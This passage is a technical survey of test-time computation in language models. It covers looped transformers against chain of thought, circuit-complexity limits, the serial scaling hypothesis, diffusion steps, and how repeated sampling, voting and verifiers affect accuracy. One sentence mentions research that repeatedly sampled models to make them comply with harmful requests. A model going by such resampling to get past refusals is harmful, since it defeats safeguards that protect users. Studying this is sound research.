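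A looped model can do more than a model that writes tokens in the same number of steps when the problem has many independent parts. For example, combining 1,024 permutations in pairs takes 1,023 compositions in ten rounds. A looped model can do all the compositions in a round at once, at different positions, so about ten loops are enough. A model that writes each result as a token needs over a thousand passes in sequence. Xu and Sato generalize this to any computation that can be drawn as a network of dependent operations. A chain of thought can carry out the computation with a number of tokens proportional to the network's size, while a looped model can do it with a number of loops proportional to the network's depth, which corresponds to the number of rounds in the example.

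They also prove that, with (log n)^k steps each, looped models can solve everything in TC^k, while a chain can solve only problems in TC^(k−1). The looped models are therefore strictly stronger if the two classes differ. This advantage disappears if every operation depends on the one before. For example, if repeatedly adding a number to its reverse has no shortcut, a thousand additions need on the order of a thousand steps with either method.

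Looping reduces serial depth but takes more total work, because each loop recomputes every position, while a written token adds only one. In the permutation example, ten loops over 1,024 positions make 10,240 updates. The chain makes about 2,050, half to read the prompt and half to write the results. If a loop contains as many layers as a written token passes through, the looped model does five times the work at about a hundredth of the serial depth. Xu and Sato still consider it fair to compare one loop with one token because the two take similar amounts of time. Much of the hardware sits idle while it fetches the stored data needed to write a token, and a loop uses that capacity. This argument depends on current hardware and is not part of the theorem.

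Chain of thought keeps some advantages:

- **Memory.** Every written token enlarges the record that later steps can consult, while a loop has only the positions it started with. Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, had to assume that the results a looped model holds at one time grow no faster than n. The 2026 version instead lets the model itself grow with the computation.
- **Randomness.** A model can choose its tokens at random, which helps it estimate how many solutions a set of constraints has, or draw one of them at random. Xu and Sato prove that there are cases, under standard assumptions, in which a chain can do this and a looped model can't. The looped models in this comparison are deterministic, so the advantage comes from chance and not from writing as such.
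- **Length.** Merrill and Sabharwal call chain of thought more powerful than looping with padding, because it reaches P and not just NC. But this compares polynomially many tokens with far fewer loops. According to Xu and Sato, a looped model can imitate a deterministic chain of T tokens with T loops.

### Trading tokens for loops

In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) connect the two methods with a model that repeats its block L times for every token it writes. They start with an existing simulation in which a transformer runs a Turing machine using queues. At each step, the machine takes one symbol from the front of every queue and adds one at the back. The original simulation produces a token at every step, while the new one performs a step in each loop and writes only every L-th state.

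In their example, one queue holds seven symbols and L is 3. The pass at position 3 performs steps 9, 10 and 11 of the machine, then writes the starting state for step 12. A symbol waits six steps before it reaches the front, so these steps need the symbols added at steps 3, 4 and 5. All three are stored two positions earlier, at position 1, one for each loop. The symbols must line up with the loops in this way because each loop can read only what the same loop stored at earlier positions. Zhou and Lu adjust the queue lengths so that they line up for any permitted L.

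The number of written tokens and the length of text that attention must cover both shrink by a factor of L. The total amount of stored data and the number of sequential block executions don't change, so the model gets no faster in serial terms. Xu and Sato's looped models, by contrast, save time by working on many parts of a problem at once. Zhou and Lu keep the model size fixed, and their loops perform hidden steps that would otherwise appear as text. The number of visible tokens is therefore a poor measure of serial depth. For example, a looped model that writes 100 tokens with 50 loops each runs its block 5,000 times in sequence.

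The construction leaves a large gap by assuming that the input is already stored in the right arrangement for every loop. Zhou and Lu do not count the computation needed to arrange it or prove that reading a prompt would produce that arrangement. They report no experiments.

### What weights can express and what training finds

The constructions above show that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. The upper limits, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out in the 2023 paper, hold however the model is trained, because if no weights can solve a problem with a given number of steps, no training method can produce a model that does.

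Li and colleagues tested whether training can find such weights. They trained transformers from scratch on the shuffle, repeated squaring modulo a prime, circuit evaluation and addition modulo a fixed number. Some models learned to give only the answer, while others learned to write out the intermediate results first. A third group had the same intermediate results as training targets but could not read them back as input. This group shows whether the chain helps only by giving the model more information to learn from.

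On the first three tasks, which theorists believe are hard to parallelize, the models that wrote out their steps always did best, and the difference was largest for models with few layers. On modular addition, which TC0 circuits can compute, shallow models in the third group also did well at moderate lengths. These results fit the theory closely, but the researchers designed the chains themselves and trained the models to reproduce them. The experiments show that a model can learn to carry out a serial method when someone supplies the steps, which is easier than discovering them.

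Hidden steps may be even harder to learn. Zhou and Lu conjecture that their models would be difficult to train when L is large, because the training text would contain only every L-th state and no direct guidance on the steps in between.

Writing a token also does not always add depth. In a 2022 experiment that Li and colleagues discuss, a model wrote dots instead of its reasoning, one for each token the reasoning would have used, and did no better than when it answered directly. The theory explains why the dots didn't help. They are the same whatever the model has computed, so they carry no result back to the first layer. Like padding, they add width rather than depth, and attempts to benefit from padding in practice have had mixed results.

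Meaningful text can also add little serial computation. Suppose a model tests fifty candidate answers one after another, using 20 tokens for each test and never drawing on an earlier one. It writes 1,000 tokens, but its longest chain of dependent steps is about 20 tokens, plus the final choice. Fifty separate attempts of 20 tokens each could run the same tests.

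## Problems that many short attempts cannot solve

The steps of many problems depend on each other, unlike those fifty tests. A short attempt may end before it has found any evidence about the answer, and a vote among such attempts only counts guesses. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a standard assumption, that this happens with a simple question about networks. In a network of n points joined by two-way links, a path leads from a starting point s to exactly one of two targets, t₁ and t₂, and the question is which one. A guess is right half the time, and a path from s to the correct target proves the answer.

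### Why voting adds no depth

Mirtaheri and colleagues compared one long chain of thought with a majority vote among many very short ones. If the long chain's length can grow as a fixed power of n, the model can always answer correctly by using breadth-first search, which visits every point one link from s, then every point two links away, and so on. Each short chain has a constant number of tokens, but the number of chains can also grow as any fixed power of n. For every such voting scheme, there are arbitrarily large networks on which the majority vote is right with a probability below 1/2 + 1/n.

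This second half of the theorem assumes that TC0 does not contain L, the class of problems that programs with logarithmic memory can solve. Connectivity in a network of two-way links is among the hardest problems in L, so constant-depth threshold circuits that solved it could solve everything in L. The proof shows that a successful vote would provide such circuits:

1. A constant number of tokens takes a constant number of forward passes. Each pass fits in TC0, so the whole chain does too, with some random bits as extra input to imitate the sampling of tokens.
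2. The chains sit side by side in the circuit. They add gates but no depth.
3. The vote is a single threshold gate.
4. Suppose the vote has even a slight advantage over guessing on every network. Repeating it polynomially many times and voting again makes errors so rare that some fixed choice of random bits gives the right answer for every input of a given length. A circuit with those bits built in needs no randomness.
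5. Ordinary connectivity (does s reach t at all?) reduces to the question with two targets. Make two copies of the network, start in one of them at random, and ask which copy's t the start reaches. If s reaches t, the answer always names the right copy. If it doesn't, the copies look identical and the answer is right only half the time, which repeated trials reveal.

Extra attempts don't help here because combining them by majority vote adds only one layer of gates (the third step). The same argument covers any other rule that a constant-depth circuit can apply, including best-of-n when a model scores each attempt in a single pass.

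The theorem compares two extremes, so it doesn't cover chains that grow with the network but stay much shorter than a full search. It shows that hard networks exist, but not how common they are. Connectivity also doesn't require much serial depth. Log-depth transformers can solve it, so attempts with slightly more depth, for example from looping, could too.

### Counting queries

Mirtaheri and colleagues studied chains of intermediate length by replacing the transformer with a simpler abstraction, the vertex query model. An algorithm in this model is given the names of s, t₁ and t₂, and can get information about the network only by querying a point, which returns a list of that point's neighbours. The number of queries represents the length of the chain of thought.

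In one example, there are two separate paths of ten points each, and the names of the points are shuffled. The start s is at one end of the first path, one target is at the other end, and the second target is at an end of the other path. The algorithm can find which target is on the same path as s with nine queries. It looks up the neighbours of s, then those of the next point, and so on, until the ninth query reveals the end of the path.

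With four queries or fewer, the algorithm is right with a probability of exactly 1/2. When the two paths are laid side by side, there are nine positions at which each path has a link. A query about one point reveals only the links on either side of it, so four queries reveal links at no more than eight positions. This leaves at least one position where neither path's link has been revealed. Even if all the other links were known, there would still be two loose ends on the left and two on the right, which could join straight across or crosswise. These two possibilities are equally likely and give opposite answers. For paths of L points, L − 1 queries are always enough, and (L − 2)/2 or fewer are no better than guessing. The theorem does not settle the range in between.

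A vote among a thousand chains of four queries each is also no more accurate than a coin flip if the chains treat the names as arbitrary, because each chain's answers then have the same distribution whichever target is correct. Together, however, the thousand chains may have revealed every link in the network. A final step that pooled the links instead of the votes would then have all the information it needed, but it would still have to solve the original problem.

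A critic could object that the short chains in this example had no chance, since they ended before any search could have reached a target. The bridge graph answers this objection. It consists of d stages in a row, and each stage offers two routes to the next junction, one with l links and one with 2l. The network contains two identical copies, with one target at the end of each. Mirtaheri and colleagues analysed this graph in a restricted version of the model, where an algorithm can ask only about s and points that earlier queries have returned. For any δ between 0 and 1:

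- some algorithm that makes (1 + δ)·2ld queries succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−dδ²/2);
- every algorithm that makes at most (1 − δ)·(3/2)ld queries succeeds with a probability of at most 1/2 + e^(−3dδ²/4).

Suppose that d is 1,000, l is 10 and δ is 0.2. The shortest path to the target has 10,000 links. An algorithm can't distinguish the short route from the long one until it has followed one of them for ten links, so it picks the wrong route first at about half the junctions, and each mistake adds at least ten queries. A chain of 12,000 queries has only 2,000 more than the shortest path requires, so it reaches the target only if it chooses correctly at 800 or more of the 1,000 junctions. By the theorem, its advantage over a coin flip is at most e^(−30), or about 10^(−13). A vote would need more than 10^24 such chains to be right two times in three. A single chain of 24,000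 queries, twice as long, fails at most about twice in a billion runs.

The vertex query model is an assumption about transformers. Mirtaheri and colleagues motivate it with earlier findings that constant-depth transformers can follow only a few links of a network at once, but they concede that it has no direct theoretical backing. A real model can probably follow several links in one pass, because its layers can combine short paths into longer ones. That might reduce the number of tokens by a factor that depends on the number of layers. The exponential gap for bridge graphs would remain only if a single pass can't follow enough links to distinguish the short route from the long one.

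### Trained models on bridge graphs

Mirtaheri and colleagues tested this assumption by training four-layer transformers on bridge graphs of one to five stages, with a dead end added at each junction. Each model learned from one of three kinds of written chain: the shortest path from s to the target, the path found by a depth-first search (which follows one branch as far as it goes before trying another), or the full list of points the search visited, including wrong turns. The three training sets had the same number of tokens. A chain counted as evidence if it started at s, ended at a target and added only points adjacent to earlier ones.

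| Training chains | Valid evidence on five stages |
|---|---|
| Full search | 100% |
| Path found by the search | 11.16% |
| Shortest path | 0.0% |

The models trained on shortest paths behaved as if they chose a branch at random at every junction. The first junction has three branches and each later one has four, so a random walker that never retraces its steps follows the shortest path through d stages with probability 1/(3·4^(d−1)). This is 1 in 48 for three stages and 1 in 768 for five, and the measured success rates followed this formula. As the query model assumes, the models evidently couldn't look ahead to see which branch was short.

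Parallel sampling improved these models' accuracy only as fast as repeated lucky guesses would. The researchers used best-of-n with a perfect check of the evidence, and guessed at random if no chain passed. At a success rate of 1 in 768 per chain, this method needs about 1,770 chains to reach 95% accuracy, while a model trained on full searches needed one. Each further stage quadruples the number of chains that sampling needs.

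The comparison partly reflects the training data, since a model trained only on shortest paths has never seen a recovery from a wrong turn. But in a second experiment, the same small network learned to recover. Mirtaheri and colleagues started with a model trained on the paths found by the search, then repeatedly fine-tuned it on those of its own chains that passed the check. After four rounds, its evidence accuracy on three stages had risen from 21.16% to 92.02%, and its chains had grown longer. The number of layers also affected how much a model had to write. Two-layer models failed on larger graphs when they listed only newly visited points, but succeeded when they also wrote out every step back.

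The researchers also cut the full-search model's chains short and sampled many of them. Below a certain length, even exponentially many samples couldn't make up for the missing steps. They are less consistent about longer chains. In their results for the small models, longer chains always made better use of a fixed number of tokens, but in their discussion they say that parallel sampling becomes the better choice once chains are long enough.

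They then gave a two-stage bridge graph to three open models with 32 billion parameters: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Qwen3-32B and s1-32B. The paper's example prompt lists the links of a 34-point network in which the shortest path to the correct target has only four links. For each of 32 random labellings, every model wrote up to 64 chains of 4,096 tokens. Whenever a model produced a stop marker early, the software replaced it with the word "wait". The researchers then cut the chains at regular intervals, made the model answer at each cut, and calculated how often a majority vote would be correct with different numbers of chains.

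All three models were near chance without a chain of thought and became highly accurate with a long one. They needed roughly a thousand tokens before accuracy rose noticeably, and voting helped only after that point. Many of these tokens described a plan rather than followed links, so the threshold partly reflects the models' habits. The complexity theorem can't explain failure on such a small network, because a few dozen layers are enough to solve it, given padding. The models probably failed in a single pass because training had not taught them such a method. Mirtaheri and colleagues present the results as curves with a standard deviation of up to 0.08. These results support the narrower claim that sampling more short chains doesn't help a current model when those chains are no better than guesses.

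### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

A shallow method can solve connectivity, so connectivity is not evidence that any problem requires a long chain of steps. Liu and colleagues made a broader claim at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. According to their Serial Scaling Hypothesis, progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and the prediction of physical systems, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem inherently serial only if it lies outside NC.

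P-completeness is the main tool for identifying such problems. A problem is P-complete if it belongs to P and a program with logarithmic memory can translate every other problem in P into it. The translation is easy to run in parallel, so a shallow circuit for one P-complete problem would give shallow circuits for all of P, which few theorists expect. The standard example is circuit evaluation, or the circuit value problem. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) lists others with more practical uses, such as linear programming (finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints) and deciding whether a given grammar can produce a given string.

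Liu and colleagues begin with Rule 110, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that produces a new row at every step. A new cell is 1 unless the three cells above it are 000, 100 or 111. If the first row is 00001, with zeros beyond both ends, the next rows are 00011, 00111 and 01101. This simple system can imitate any computer program, given a suitable first row, and predicting a cell in the Nth row is P-complete.

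They conclude that a prediction has to simulate every row "without shortcuts", which is a stronger claim than P-completeness supports. A cell ten rows down depends on only 21 cells, so a table with 2^21 entries, about two million, lets a program jump ten rows at a time. Assuming that some problems in P cannot be solved at a depth that grows only as a power of log N, P-completeness implies that this one can't be either. A method that used more processors to cut a million steps to a thousand might still exist, and the problem would still count as inherently serial.

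Their second example is the motion of many bodies that collide or exert forces on each other. In 1982 Fredkin and Toffoli designed a computer that works only by billiard balls bouncing off each other and off walls. Anyone who could quickly predict the positions of such balls, even with limited precision, could quickly predict the result of any computation. Liu and colleagues extend the argument to video. A model that keeps track of every object can compute the next frame in one step. If it loses track of an object that has moved out of view, it has to work through all the collisions since it last saw the object. They suggest that this may explain why generated videos often violate the laws of physics, but they have not tested this directly.

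### A theorem about decisions

Liu and colleagues proved a new theorem about decision making, again assuming that P contains inherently serial problems. It starts from a circuit with alternating layers of AND and OR gates. The task is to find the depth of the deepest gate that outputs 1 on a given input. Kirousis and Spirakis showed in 1988 that this is P-complete, even if the answer only has to be correct to within a constant factor.

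The theorem turns this task into a game. A player sees such a circuit next to a plain chain of k gates, all of which output 1. The player first selects a gate in one of the two, and the other disappears. The player can then select one more gate per turn. At the end, the reward is the depth of the deepest selected gate, or nothing if any selected gate outputs 0. A good player therefore keeps the circuit if its deepest gate that outputs 1 is deeper than k, and takes the chain otherwise.

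Suppose that some shallow method of choosing moves always earns at least half the best possible reward. Take a circuit whose deepest 1 is at depth 100. The player must keep the circuit if the chain is shorter than 50 and must take the chain if it is longer than 200. Offering chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and noting where the player switches, would therefore estimate the depth to within a constant factor. All the offers can be made at the same time, so the procedure would be shallow, which contradicts the result of Kirousis and Spirakis. The same argument works for any fixed fraction of the best reward, so every shallow method earns less than that fraction in some game of this kind.

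The theorem concerns the worst game in an artificial family. Liu and colleagues name several ways around it, including using a slow learning procedure to discover a good policy and then compressing it into a fast one, or accepting terrible results in rare cases where the application can tolerate them. They also argue, without a proof, that learning by trial and error is serial, because a learner has to play each episode step by step to find out how it ends. Running many episodes in parallel makes the estimates less noisy but doesn't shorten any episode. As practical support, they cite a simulated humanoid movement experiment in which a network with 8 layers of width 256 outperformed one with 4 layers of width 4,096.

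### Mathematical questions

The case for mathematical questions is much weaker. Liu and colleagues point out that a solver can write a grade-school word problem as a network of arithmetic operations and evaluate them in order, which resembles the circuit value problem with numbers instead of bits. But this describes only one way to solve a word problem. To prove hardness, they would have to show that word problems can express arbitrarily deep circuits with no shallow solution. Perhaps a long enough problem written for that purpose could do so, but real grade-school problems have only a handful of steps, fewer than the number of layers in a modern transformer.

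For competition problems, they suggest only that finding the right approach is likely to be serial too. They mention that longer chains beat majority votes on standard benchmarks, but a longer chain can also help by checking its work or trying a second method, so this result doesn't settle whether these problems are serial. They call mathematical questions "likely" serial, yet in a summary elsewhere they describe transformers as "provably incapable" of solving the general case in a single pass, which is a stronger claim than their proof supports.

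### Diffusion models and their many steps

In diffusion models, more steps may not mean more serial depth. These models generate images or text by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, each of which works on the result of the one before. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the steps add only a constant amount of serial computation. If the network that performs each step is in TC0, the model can reliably solve only problems in TC0, even with unlimited steps.

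The reason is that the steps converge. The network's training aims at one target distribution of answers, and additional steps only bring the model's output closer to it. A theorem by Li and Yan bounds the remaining distance after T steps by

c · (d (log T)³/T + ε √(log T)),

where d is roughly the number of dimensions in which correct solutions can vary, ε is the network's average error in judging how to remove noise, and c is a constant. The size of the problem does not appear in the bound. If d is fixed and ε is small enough, some fixed T already makes the correct answer more likely than all the wrong ones together. A fixed number of steps in TC0 stays in TC0, and a vote among many runs with fixed random bits removes the randomness, as in the proof about short chains.

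The theorem needs both conditions. In *Perfect diffusion is TC^0*, Liu (2025) proved an earlier version for networks with no error, and showed that the limit disappears if the network doesn't have to match any target distribution, because its steps could then be built to imitate an arbitrary computer program. If longer problems need longer answers, d may grow with the problem, and the theorem may no longer apply.

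A model's power also depends on whether it can choose the order of its steps. Some diffusion models for text start with blank positions and fill in several at a time. Svete and Sabharwal consider a model that picks the positions at random and predicts each of them perfectly. It might have to fill in the final answer first, so it must be able to find that answer in a single pass, and its other steps therefore add no power. The model in their own analysis can instead choose which positions to fill and revise them later. Such a model can simulate a chain of thought by filling in one token per step, although the construction needs extra blank positions. It can also recognize every regular language, including the five-ball shuffle, in a number of steps proportional to log n, because it can combine many pairs of neighbouring parts of the input in parallel.

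In an experiment that Liu describes, a diffusion model that filled in all the missing digits of a Sudoku at once solved easy puzzles but failed on hard ones. It did better when it filled in fewer digits at a time, and best when it filled in one.

### Worst cases, rough answers and searches

Liu and colleagues concede that their arguments concern the worst case. A problem can be inherently serial in general even though a parallel method handles most of the cases that arise in practice. Connectivity has a similar but smaller gap between hard cases and common ones. If every pair of connected people in a social network is at most six links apart, a fixed number of layers can find the connection, however many people there are. Billiard balls form a computer only if someone sets them up as one, and a formula gives the position of a planet circling a star without simulating each orbit. How often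 the hard cases arise in research or engineering is an empirical question that Liu and colleagues say needs more study.

Approximation can also avoid the need for a long serial computation. We can calculate the pressure of a gas without following every molecule, and a learner can act well while looking only a limited number of steps ahead. But approximation doesn't always help. Estimating the depth of the deepest 1 in a circuit to within any constant factor is still P-complete, and Liu and colleagues name linear programming as another problem that is P-complete to approximate. In a chaotic or computer-like system, a small early error can change the whole outcome, so the approximation has to preserve the facts that later steps depend on.

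The third concession matters most for parallel sampling. For problems harder than those in P, the amount of computation becomes the main obstacle, and its depth matters less. Suppose someone needs a setting of 40 switches that satisfies a long list of constraints. There are about 1.1 trillion settings, and each can be checked quickly and independently of the others. If nobody knows a better method than trying them all, a million machines finish as early as one machine that is a million times faster, so a long chain of thought gains nothing from its extra depth.

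Sudoku, which Liu and colleagues use to illustrate serial problems, belongs at least partly to this group. On grids of unlimited size it is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. If a solver has to guess a digit, different processors can explore different guesses at the same time, even though the deductions that follow each guess may be serial.

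Easy checking alone doesn't make parallel attempts effective. A complete history of Rule 110 is easy to check because separate processors can compare every cell with the three above it. Liu and colleagues point out that one could in principle generate such histories at random until one passes, but the expected number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of steps. The direct method computes each row from the last, without guessing. Checking a path on the bridge graph is also easy, yet a single search that records its wrong turns needs far less total work than independent attempts that repeat them. Parallel attempts do well when an answer is easy to check and a failed attempt gives little information that would help the next one.

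Parallel attempts are more useful than these examples suggest, because language models rarely guess at random. If each attempt has a 1% chance of finding the right idea, and a checker can recognize it, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of finding it.

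## What repeated sampling gains and where it stops

A model with a 1% chance per attempt gets to a 95% chance with about 300 attempts because the batch fails only if every attempt in it fails. If each attempt at a question is correct with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Coverage for that question is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct is 99.997% when p is 10%, 63.4% when p is 1%, and only 1.0% when p is 0.01%. When p is small, reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts, which is 30,000 for a p of 0.01%. A hundred attempts use about the same compute whatever p is, so the benefit depends on how likely the model already is to solve the question in one attempt.

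### Why average coverage rises slowly

A benchmark mixes questions of very different difficulty, and its average coverage grows much more slowly than the coverage of any single question. Take a tiny benchmark with one question at each of the three success rates:

| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.01% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 24.9% |
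| 100 | 100.0% | 63.4% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 9.5% | 69.8% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.2% | 87.7% |

Each question goes from mostly unsolved to almost certainly solved as the number of attempts grows about a hundredfold. The average keeps rising over the whole range because the chance of solving the hardest question starts to increase only when the other two are already almost certain to be solved.

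Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, first reported this slow rise as a regular pattern. They drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics and programming. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs to fix, another model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, at a time when the best system solved 43% with one. Sampling didn't always help: no Pythia model solved a single problem from a set of programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts. Most of the curves roughly followed a power law,

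−log(coverage) ≈ a·k^(−b),

where a and b depend on the model and the task. Once coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of questions still unsolved. If b is 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many attempts.

The power law appears only in the average over many questions. The formula for one question makes failures shrink exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked 128 mathematics problems and found that each followed the exponential formula. After k attempts, a model has probably solved most questions whose p is well above 1/k and few of those whose p is well below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of questions with p below 1/k. If the density of questions near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), that share shrinks as k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also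 proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b requires this distribution of very hard questions.

Their account also explains an exception. In an earlier experiment, researchers repeatedly tried to make models comply with harmful requests, and the average success rate followed a power law for most models. It rose faster for Llama 3 8B because every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, leaving no very hard cases to slow the average.

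The spread of difficulty also matters to anyone who forecasts coverage from average accuracy. The three questions in the table have an average p of 3.7%. Putting that number into the formula for one question gives 97.6% coverage at 100 attempts, when the true average is 54.8%. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, point out that this shortcut can only err upwards, because coverage rises ever more slowly as p increases. They instead assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, which gives an average coverage of

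1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β),

where B is the beta function and α and β set the shape of the curve. If all values of p are equally likely (α = β = 1), this is simply k/(k + 1). Roberts and colleagues used such formulas to choose a model's size before training. A small model is cheap to run, so a fixed budget buys more attempts, and their calculations favoured smaller models trained on far more text than usual. They fitted the formulas to models with fewer than a billion parameters on simple tasks, and they counted coverage as success, which assumes that somebody can recognize the correct attempt.

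### Curves that level off

Coverage may stop rising well short of 100%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 very hard mathematics problems from the FrontierMath benchmark. One run solved 29% and two runs together solved 35%, but going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5 percentage points, bringing coverage to 46%. If the gains keep shrinking at the same rate, coverage will level off below 50%. A hundred further attempts at each of ten unsolved problems produced no correct answer.

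Such an experiment can't distinguish a p of zero from a very small p. Epoch AI gives the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. Then p is 1 in 1,024, and it takes about 710 attempts to have an even chance of success. With 20 such steps, it takes about 727,000. Some of the unsolved problems may also have had wrong answer keys, in which case no number of attempts would help.

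The apparent ceiling was specific to GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the later GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems whose solutions its developer could see and 42% on the others, or about half overall. That is higher than GPT-5 would probably have reached with further sampling.

### Finding an answer and recognizing it

A system that must submit one answer needs to find a correct attempt and then pick it out. For any rule that selects one of the attempts,

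final accuracy = coverage × conversion,

where conversion is the probability that the rule picks a correct attempt when there is one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, use this identity to locate where a system loses correct answers.

Early results from Brown and colleagues already showed a large loss of this kind. On mathematics problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. They tried selecting answers by majority vote and with learned scoring models, but over the same range, accuracy under the rule that gained most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The share of covered problems that this rule answered correctly therefore fell from 49% to 42%. The newly covered problems had only a few correct attempts among thousands of wrong ones, and neither voting nor a scoring model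 could identify them.

Coverage can also overstate a model's ability. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing reaches 99% coverage after 16 attempts. Coverage is more informative on FrontierMath, where the answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated expressions that are almost impossible to guess.

### What a vote converges on

As the number of attempts grows, a majority vote settles on the model's most probable answer, right or wrong, because each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability in a single attempt. The accuracy of a very large vote on any one question is therefore either 1 or 0, as *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out. More varied attempts can raise coverage by making rare correct answers more likely to appear, but they may not help a vote, or may even harm it if they shift probability away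 from the correct answer.

More votes can make a system less accurate. Suppose half the questions on a yes-or-no test are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct answer per attempt, and half are misleading, with a 40% chance. A single attempt scores 65% on average. A majority vote of three attempts scores 66.2%, because it gains more on the easy questions than it loses on the misleading ones. A vote of five scores 65.4%, and very large votes approach 50%, because they get almost every easy question right and almost every misleading one wrong. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites research that found this rise and fall in practice, but the pattern isn't universal. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) found that one open model's voting accuracy generally grew with the number of attempts on four benchmarks, then levelled off at the accuracy of the model's most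 frequent answers.

### How many attempts a choice needs

When the correct answer is the most probable one, the number of votes needed depends on its margin Δ over the most common wrong answer. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 20% of the time, so Δ is 0.1. After n attempts, the correct answer leads by nΔ votes on average, while the standard deviation of the lead grows only as √n. With 100 attempts, the average lead is ten votes and its standard deviation is seven, so the wrong answer still wins fairly often. The lead becomes reliable when n is several times 1/Δ². With m possible answers, *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) bounds the chance of error by (m − 1)·e^(−nΔ²/2), which shrinks exponentially with n.

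Best-of-n can manage with far fewer attempts. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, proved that to be right with probability 1 − δ,

- a majority vote needs at most 2 log(1/δ)/Δ² attempts;
- best-of-n needs at most 2 log(1/δ)/Δ attempts.

For a margin Δ of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, the first method needs about 600 attempts and the second about 60. The paper also constructs hard cases in which 1/Δ² attempts are not enough for the first method and 1/Δ are not enough for the second, so the gap between them does exist in the worst case.

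The comparison favours best-of-n, however, because the theorem assumes a scoring rule that ranks the correct answer above all others. Huang and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that the model's own probability for each answer is such a rule whenever Δ is positive. But those probabilities aren't given, and a vote is already a way of estimating them from samples. With a perfect scorer, the margin doesn't matter, because one correct attempt is enough. If p is 30%, nine attempts include a correct one 96% of the time. If p is 1% and a popular wrong answer has 30%, best-of-n with a perfect scorer needs about 300 attempts, while a large vote will almost certainly fail.

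A system can save samples by deciding when to stop as the answers come in. Komiyama and colleagues keep sampling answers to a question until the evidence that the leading answer is the model's most probable one passes a threshold. If the first few answers agree, sampling stops early, which leaves more samples for questions where the vote is close. The method approaches the result of an infinitely large vote with less compute, but it can't improve on that result.

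### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Few verifiers are perfect outside formal proof, where a program can check every step. If a verifier sometimes rejects a correct answer, the system can usually make up for it with more attempts. Accepting a wrong answer does lasting damage, because the system stops there and submits it. Suppose that a verifier accepts every correct attempt and also a share f of the wrong ones. If the system samples until something passes, its accuracy on the question is

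p / (p + (1 − p)·f).

When f is 5%, this accuracy is 83% if p is 20%, but only 17% if p is 1%. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so a larger budget doesn't change the accuracy.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models sample programs for two sets of short programming tasks until one passed the original tests, then checked the accepted programs with a much larger set of tests. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. For several of these models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, and no amount of resampling with the same tests could close that gap. Most of the wrong programs that passed came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the accuracy that resampling can reach.

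Extra attempts can do harm if wrong answers are penalized. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program and subtracted between zero and eight points for a wrong one that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though they didn't subtract anything for computation. If nothing has passed after several attempts, the task is probably hard, and whatever passes later is more likely to be wrong. In the example with a p of 1%, an accepted answer is wrong 83% of the time, so giving up is better than submitting if an error loses as many points as a success gains.

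A learned scoring model has a similar weakness, because best-of-n picks the answer with the highest score, which may not be the best answer. A larger batch is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the scorer badly overrates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n can be optimal with a well-chosen n if the model produces good answers often enough, but that answer quality eventually declines as n grows. It also presents a selection method that relies less on high scores and avoids this decline.

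Even without a decline, the answer that best-of-n selects may change from batch to batch, however large the batches are. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) uses this variation by repeatedly drawing smaller batches from the pool of attempts, finding the highest-scoring answer in each, and submitting the answer that wins most often. Suppose the correct answer wins 45% of batches and no wrong answer wins more than 20%. Ordinary best-of-n is then right less than half the time, while the most frequent winner is nearly always right if the pool is large enough to estimate these shares. The method fails if the scorer usually ranks one particular wrong answer highest.

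### Copies with the same blind spots

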